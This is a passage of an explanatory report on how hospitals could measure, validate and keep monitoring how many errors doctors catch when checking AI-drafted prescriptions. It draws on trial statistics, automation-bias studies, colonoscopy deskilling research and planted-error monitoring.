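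Errors of different kinds can therefore bring the covariance closer to zero. For it to be negative, doctors would have to catch a larger share of the AI's errors than usual in the cases where the AI does worse than usual. If they missed 16% of errors in the hospitals' easy cases and 6% in the hard ones, their average miss rate would still be 15%, but only about 44 errors a year would get through, and the risk reduction factor would be 13.

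This could happen if the cases are hard for the AI because the record is incomplete but the doctor knows the patient. She might remember an allergy that nobody wrote down. It is much less likely if the patient has a rare disease or an unusual combination of medicines, which would be hard for both the doctor and the AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby are sceptical of multiplying failure rates, even for two AI systems deliberately built to differ. Some situations are hard to interpret, so every component may fail on them together, and testers keep finding new ones however many they have already examined. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate independence. Their argument is convincing for a pair of systems that should fail together once in 100 million times, because testers would almost never see a joint failure. But the hospitals' uncaught errors are common enough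 to count, so the hospitals can measure the combined rate without assuming independence.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* cites the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in its favour, but those experiments also give reason for caution. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. They should usually have done better if their errors and the AI's had been complementary and they had known whose answer to trust.

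### When the AI checks the person

In the laboratory argument an AI checks people's work, whereas the hospitals want credit for people checking an AI's work. This reversal doesn't change the covariance due to shared difficulty, because a rare disease that is hard for both the people and the AI is hard for them whichever goes first.

How much the person and the AI influence each other depends on which goes first. If a doctor writes a prescription and an AI then checks it, she has made her decision before the AI could affect it, and fatigue doesn't impair the AI's checking late in her shift. Designers can also withhold her answer from the AI until it has produced its own. If the AI writes the draft and the doctor checks it, she starts from a plausible answer and has to stay alert for rare errors, which people do badly. The argument from complementary errors is therefore considerably stronger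 when the AI checks the person.

Overestimating how many errors the check catches also does less harm when the AI checks the doctor. If doctors' prescriptions are already acceptably safe, adding an AI check that catches fewer errors than expected may waste money, but patients are no worse off as long as the doctors stay as careful as before. When the doctor checks the AI, hospitals use the errors she is expected to catch to justify a less reliable AI, so if she catches fewer, more errors reach patients than the hospitals planned for.

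With the mammography software, one arrangement can easily turn into the other. Its designers meant it to catch what a reader had overlooked. Strigini and colleagues say the reader is supposed to examine the films without the software's marks, then look at the marks and review her judgement. But they point out that nothing forces her to work in that order, and that looking at the films and marks together is probably faster. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were instructed to look at the films first, but the marks still seem to have influenced them.

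A hospital could ensure that the doctor decides first by hiding the AI's draft until she has recorded her own decision. This would take extra time, and it would remove only the AI's influence on her. Some cases would still be hard for both her and the AI. The mammogram readers who never saw the software's marks still missed 43% of the cancers that the software had missed, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 2.3.

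## How a claimed detection rate could be shown and kept true

The invented hospitals need their doctors to catch at least 75% of the 200 harmful drafts a year that the guard can't block. Before claiming this rate in a safety case, the hospitals would have to measure it in conditions close to the doctors' ordinary work. They would have to keep measuring it afterwards, because the rate can change when the supplier updates the model or the doctors get used to it.

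### A trial on ordinary work

The most convincing trial would add a hidden check after the doctors' own. The AI writes drafts, and the doctors correct or sign them as usual. Before an instruction reaches a patient, specialists who haven't seen the draft do the same task from scratch, then compare their answer with what the AI wrote and what the doctor signed. The trial should include night shifts, temporary staff and the busiest wards, because volunteers with time to spare would probably catch more errors than doctors working in those conditions.

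In this design, the doctors encounter the AI's own errors, at their natural frequency, in the patients where they occur. If the AI and the doctors tend to fail on the same cases, the result already reflects that, so nobody has to estimate the covariance.

The difficulty is the amount of work. One in 500 drafts is harmful and unblocked, so the hospitals would need about 50,000 drafts to collect 100 of these. The AI system would take half a year to produce that many, and the specialists would need 5,000 hours to review them at six minutes each. The specialists will also miss some errors that the doctors missed, which makes the doctors' detection rate look higher than it is.

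A cheaper trial plants copies of the AI's past errors in new drafts. The copies must closely match the original errors, because doctors may spot a crude typing error far more easily than a plausible wrong dose. Incident reports are a poor source, since they contain only errors that somebody found. The planted errors must also be rare. Even one planted error in every 500 drafts doubles the frequency of unblocked errors, and a trial in which a fifth of the drafts are wrong would make the doctors more vigilant.

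Either way, the hospitals should split the results by severity and type of error, because doctors who catch 95% of trivial mistakes but only 40% of deadly ones may still have a good average. The trial could also help the supplier if the draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias becomes a requirement.

### How many errors a trial needs

If doctors catch a share *d* of errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* independent errors is *d*ⁿ. For a perfect score to support a claimed rate with 95% confidence, doctors at that rate must have no more than a 5% chance of achieving it by luck:

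*d*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log *d*

Showing a detection rate of at least 90% at the 5% significance level takes 29 errors, all of them caught (0.9²⁹ = 0.047), since 28 are not quite enough (0.9²⁸ = 0.052). *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (Forster, Naujoks and Keinath, 2021) gives the numbers for tests of drivers, including tests in which some drivers fail. The same numbers apply to doctors checking drafts.

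| Rate to be supported | Trials needed with no misses | With 1 miss | With 2 misses | With 4 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 | 59 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 89 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 181 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 913 |

Forster and his colleagues at BMW consider the numbers needed to show 99% detection impossible in practice and suggest expert assessment instead. A hospital that wants a factor of 100 needs evidence that doctors miss no more than one error in 100. Experts can find faults in a design, but their opinion is weak evidence of how often doctors miss errors.

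Doctors who really catch 95% of errors would also usually fail a small trial, because they have only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29. A trial with 129 errors can allow seven misses and still support a claim of 90%, and the same doctors would pass it about two times in three. But the hospitals have to choose the size in advance. Forster and colleagues advise against adding participants after a disappointing result, since this gives a bad system extra chances to pass by luck.

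### Twenty drivers

Car makers have used a small trial of this kind for years. Three European research projects called RESPONSE (1998–2008) produced a code of practice for driver-assistance systems, according to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). Under the RESPONSE code, if 20 out of 20 drivers cope with a staged problem, the car maker may infer that at least 85% of all drivers would.

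The arithmetic is sound, as 20 out of 20 supports a rate of about 86%. The link to ISO 26262 is looser, because the standard's class C2 stands for 90% or more of drivers, and supporting that figure would take 29 out of 29. *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* (Weitzel, 2013) explains that the code treats 85% as sufficient for C2. A car maker can therefore get a C2 rating, and the lower integrity level that comes with it, from a trial that doesn't quite support 90%.

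In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich applied the 20-driver rule to Tesla's Autopilot on a German test track. He told the drivers they were assessing a new car's use and comfort. They followed another car for about half an hour, until it swerved at 60 km/h to reveal a stationary target. Autopilot could not avoid the target on its own, so the driver had to brake or steer.

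Three of the 20 drivers using Autopilot hit the target, and about half came within a second of hitting it. None of the 19 people who drove the same car manually hit it or came that close. Autopilot therefore failed the test, although the difference in collisions between the groups could be due to chance. Seventeen of the 20 Autopilot drivers (85%) avoided the target, but this result shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 66%.

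Half an hour may be too short to produce the trust that comes from months of uneventful driving, and none of the drivers had used such a system before. But two features of Wiggerich's test are still worth copying in a hospital. The drivers didn't know what the test was about, and each met only one surprise, which matters because someone who has just avoided a dummy car will be looking for the next one.

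### Why a few doctors can't stand in for many

The table of sample sizes assumes that every result is independent. Results from the same doctor aren't, because careful doctors miss fewer errors than careless ones.

Suppose four doctors in five catch every error and the fifth catches half, so that the average rate is 90%. If 29 randomly chosen doctors see one error each, they have about a 5% chance of catching all 29, as expected. But if only two doctors are chosen and see 150 errors each, there is a 64% chance that both are among those who catch every error. The trial would then record 300 catches out of 300 and appear to support a rate of 99%.

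Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of errors shown, *m* is the number each doctor sees, and *ρ* measures how alike one doctor's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different doctors' results) to 1 (all the same). With a *ρ* of 0.1, 300 errors shown to ten doctors count for only about 77 independent errors. Shown to all 40 of the hospitals' doctors, they count for about 182. A trial can also include too few different errors. Showing one wrong dose to 29 doctors gives a good deal of evidence about whether doctors catch that dose, but very little about whether they would notice a missing blood thinner.

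Real differences between doctors can be large. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that followed 13 Norwegian doctors who use a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, growths that may turn into cancer. Before they used AI, the six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 12% to 37% of their examinations, depending on the doctor. Some of that spread comes from differences between patients, but the researchers still had to account for which doctor did each examination.

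### What a result would be worth

A safety case should claim the rate a trial supports, which is lower than the rate observed in the trial. The table shows this for the 200 unblocked drafts. Its figures are valid only if the errors in the trial are a fair sample of those 200 and the results are independent, so a trial with few doctors would support a lower rate.

| Errors caught in the trial | Rate supported with 95% confidence | Risk reduction factor | Harmful drafts to assume get through, out of 200 |
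|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 7.2 | 28 |
| 85 of 100 | 78% | 4.5 | 44 |
| 17 of 20 | 66% | 2.9 | 69 |
| 44 of 100 | 36% | 1.6 | 129 |

To show the 75% they need, the doctors would have to catch at least 83 errors out of 100. In the hypothetical split of the 200 errors, the doctors can't find 30 whatever they do, so even doctors who never had a lapse would catch about 85 out of 100, which leaves almost no room for mistakes. A trial that planted only findable errors wouldn't show this problem, and the hospitals would have to include the other 30 when they calculated the credit.

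If the doctors instead did as well as the teaching experts who caught 44% of altered scores, the hospitals could claim a factor of about 1.6. They could then use the system within their limit of 50 only if unblocked harmful drafts fell from 200 a year to 77.

### What raises the rate

Hospitals that get a poor result can change how doctors check drafts and repeat the trial.

The English breast-screening readers found far more of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it, so having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer might bring the largest gain. But doctors would also have to keep their own opinions after reading a fluent draft that disagreed, and the teaching experts missed most errors even though they had judged every video first.

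The randomised trial of traffic lights supports using signals about a particular output. But its gain of 7.6 percentage points was in diagnostic reasoning, so the hospitals couldn't add it to their detection rate.

Explanations have a worse record of helping people catch errors. Kasneci and Kasneci cite several experiments in which people often accepted wrong recommendations, and conclude that explanations don't reliably correct this. They favour links to the exact source of each claim, but give no figure for how many more errors people catch with them.

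Training users on the AI's typical failures is an obvious thing to try. The trial in Pakistan can't show whether training helps, because every physician in it took the same general course on AI.

Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend prompts that make the reviewer check, such as a box where she justifies the decision in her own words. At 15 seconds a draft, this would take 25,000 minutes a year, about 14% of the time the hospitals' doctors have for checking. If the box appears on every draft, reviewers may also soon start typing the same few words each time. The hospitals could reserve it for drugs like insulin, where an error is most dangerous.

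Adding a second reader helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. Suppose each doctor misses 56% of errors, so one doctor reduces undetected errors by a factor of 1.8. If their misses were independent, two doctors would both miss 31% of errors, a reduction by a factor of 3.2. With what nuclear engineers call high dependence, they would both miss 44%, a reduction by a factor of 2.3. The hospitals would pay for twice the checking time to raise the factor from 1.8 to between about 2.3 and 3.2.

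The second reader can also be software, which makes the AI a check on the person. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a common kind of precancerous polyp, from 36.7% to 44.7%. Results in everyday practice are less consistent. A trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant benefit. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found that the detection rate for larger polyps rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among inexperienced doctors, while experienced doctors did not improve. These studies all measured how many polyps doctors found, and a doctor who finds more polyps with AI may still miss the ones the AI overlooks.

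### Skills that fade

Doctors who rely on AI drafts may gradually lose the skill they need to check them. The best-known evidence, reviewed by Zhou, is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

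The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, though the researchers adjusted for this. They did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The busier doctors may have been more rushed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI and found only this study.

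The Norwegian trial has since provided a second test. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations with a larger polyp went from 28.3% to 27.2%.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the Polish result as much as it seems. The result for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unassisted examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The hospitals' doctors would be closer to the Polish case, since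 they would use AI drafts every day.

Nobody in either study was checking an AI's output, so the figures can only illustrate the possible effect. If a detection rate of 78% fell by the same proportion as in Poland, it would drop to about 61%. The hospitals could then expect about 77 harmful instructions a year instead of the 44 they had planned for. They could guard against this by having every doctor write some prescriptions without a draft, which would preserve the skill and show whether it was declining.

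### Updates and rarer errors

A model update can suddenly change the detection rate even if the doctors haven't changed. Suppose a trial finds that doctors catch 38 of the 40 errors visible in the draft, 72 of the 80 they can find by checking the record, 40 of the 50 they can find only by redoing the task, and none of the 30 they have no way to find. They catch 150 in total, which is exactly enough. The supplier then releases a version that still makes 200 unblocked errors, but 40 fewer can be found by checking the record and 40 more can't be found at all. The AI is as accurate as before, but the doctors now catch only 114 errors and miss 86.

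If the results are split by error type, the hospitals can redo this sum after every update. They would need to sample the new version's errors to see how the mixture had changed, which is much less work than a new trial with doctors. If the new version makes a new type of error, they have no detection rate for it and should assume zero.

An update that reduces the AI's errors can also make doctors less likely to catch the ones that remain. Suppose the number of unblocked errors falls from 200 to 100. Each doctor now meets two or three a year instead of five, and people search less carefully when there is less to find. If the detection rate dropped from 75% to 45%, 55 harmful instructions would get through, compared with 50 before the update. These figures are invented, but they show why a hospital can't assume the old detection rate still holds for a better model. If errors became rare enough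 to meet the limit without doctors catching any, the hospitals would no longer need credit for detection.

### Planted errors in daily work

The override rate, the share of drafts that doctors change or reject, is the easiest figure to monitor once the system is in use, but it is a bad measure of detection because it also depends on how good the drafts are and how much doctors tidy up the wording. Time spent on each draft, which Kasneci and Kasneci include among their indicators, can reveal a doctor who signs in two seconds, but a doctor can pay attention to a draft and still miss an error. Wiggerich cites test-track experiments in which drivers had severe trouble avoiding an obstacle even though their hands were on the wheel and their eyes were on the road.

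Planted errors solve the main problem with override rates, because the hospital knows how many there were to find. Airports already do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then displays a message telling the screener that the threat was artificial if she flagged it, or that she missed one if she let it pass. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener from ordinary shifts, and screeners get practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see.

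The method has weaknesses that would also apply in a hospital. Screeners may come to recognise the pictures if the library is small, and the library contains only threats that somebody has thought of. A high score shows only that the screener can spot a threat on the screen, not that she would find the object when she searched the bag.

Planting errors in prescriptions carries a danger that planting them in X-ray pictures doesn't, because a planted overdose could reach a patient. To prevent this, the software has to intercept the prescription as soon as the doctor signs it, show her the error and restore the original draft. If that mechanism can fail, the monitoring becomes a hazard and needs its own safety argument. The hospitals could instead plant errors in the records of fictional patients, but doctors who know their wards would soon recognise which patients were fictional.

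If each of the 40 doctors gets one planted error a month, or 480 a year in total, harmful drafts that reach the doctors will be more than three times as common as before. This will probably make the doctors more careful, which is good for patients, but the measured rate will then hold only while the planting continues. A hospital that stopped planting errors after a year of good results would no longer have evidence for its claim.

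Planted errors can't reveal kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet, so the hospitals also need specialists to audit drafts that doctors accepted. Small random audits are nearly useless for tracking the rate. If 50 harmful instructions a year get through, an audit of 1,000 signed drafts has a 61% chance of finding none. If the number doubles to 100, the chance is still 37%. Auditors will learn more by concentrating on drafts that have low confidence values or involve dangerous drugs, and they can add what they find to the library of planted errors.

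### When to withdraw the credit

Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to set failure thresholds in advance at which they stop or roll back a system. The hospitals can use the planted errors to set one. The doctors have to catch 150 of the 170 errors they are able to find, which is 88%. With 480 planted errors of those kinds in a year, they can miss at most 44 for the result to support that rate with 95% confidence. The limit is somewhat lower once the analysis allows for repeated results from the same doctors. Quarterly figures would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

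The hospitals should also suspend the credit, without waiting for any figure to change, if there is a new version of the model or the guard, the workload exceeds the one in the trial, or an audit finds an unfamiliar kind of error. Until they had new evidence, they would go back to assuming that the doctors catch nothing. That assumption puts them at 200 harmful instructions a year against a limit of 50, so they need to decide beforehand how to respond. They could restrict the AI to low-risk drugs or have doctors write prescriptions themselves. They should also rehearse working without the AI's drafts, because doctors who have used them for two years may be slower without them and make more mistakes of their own.
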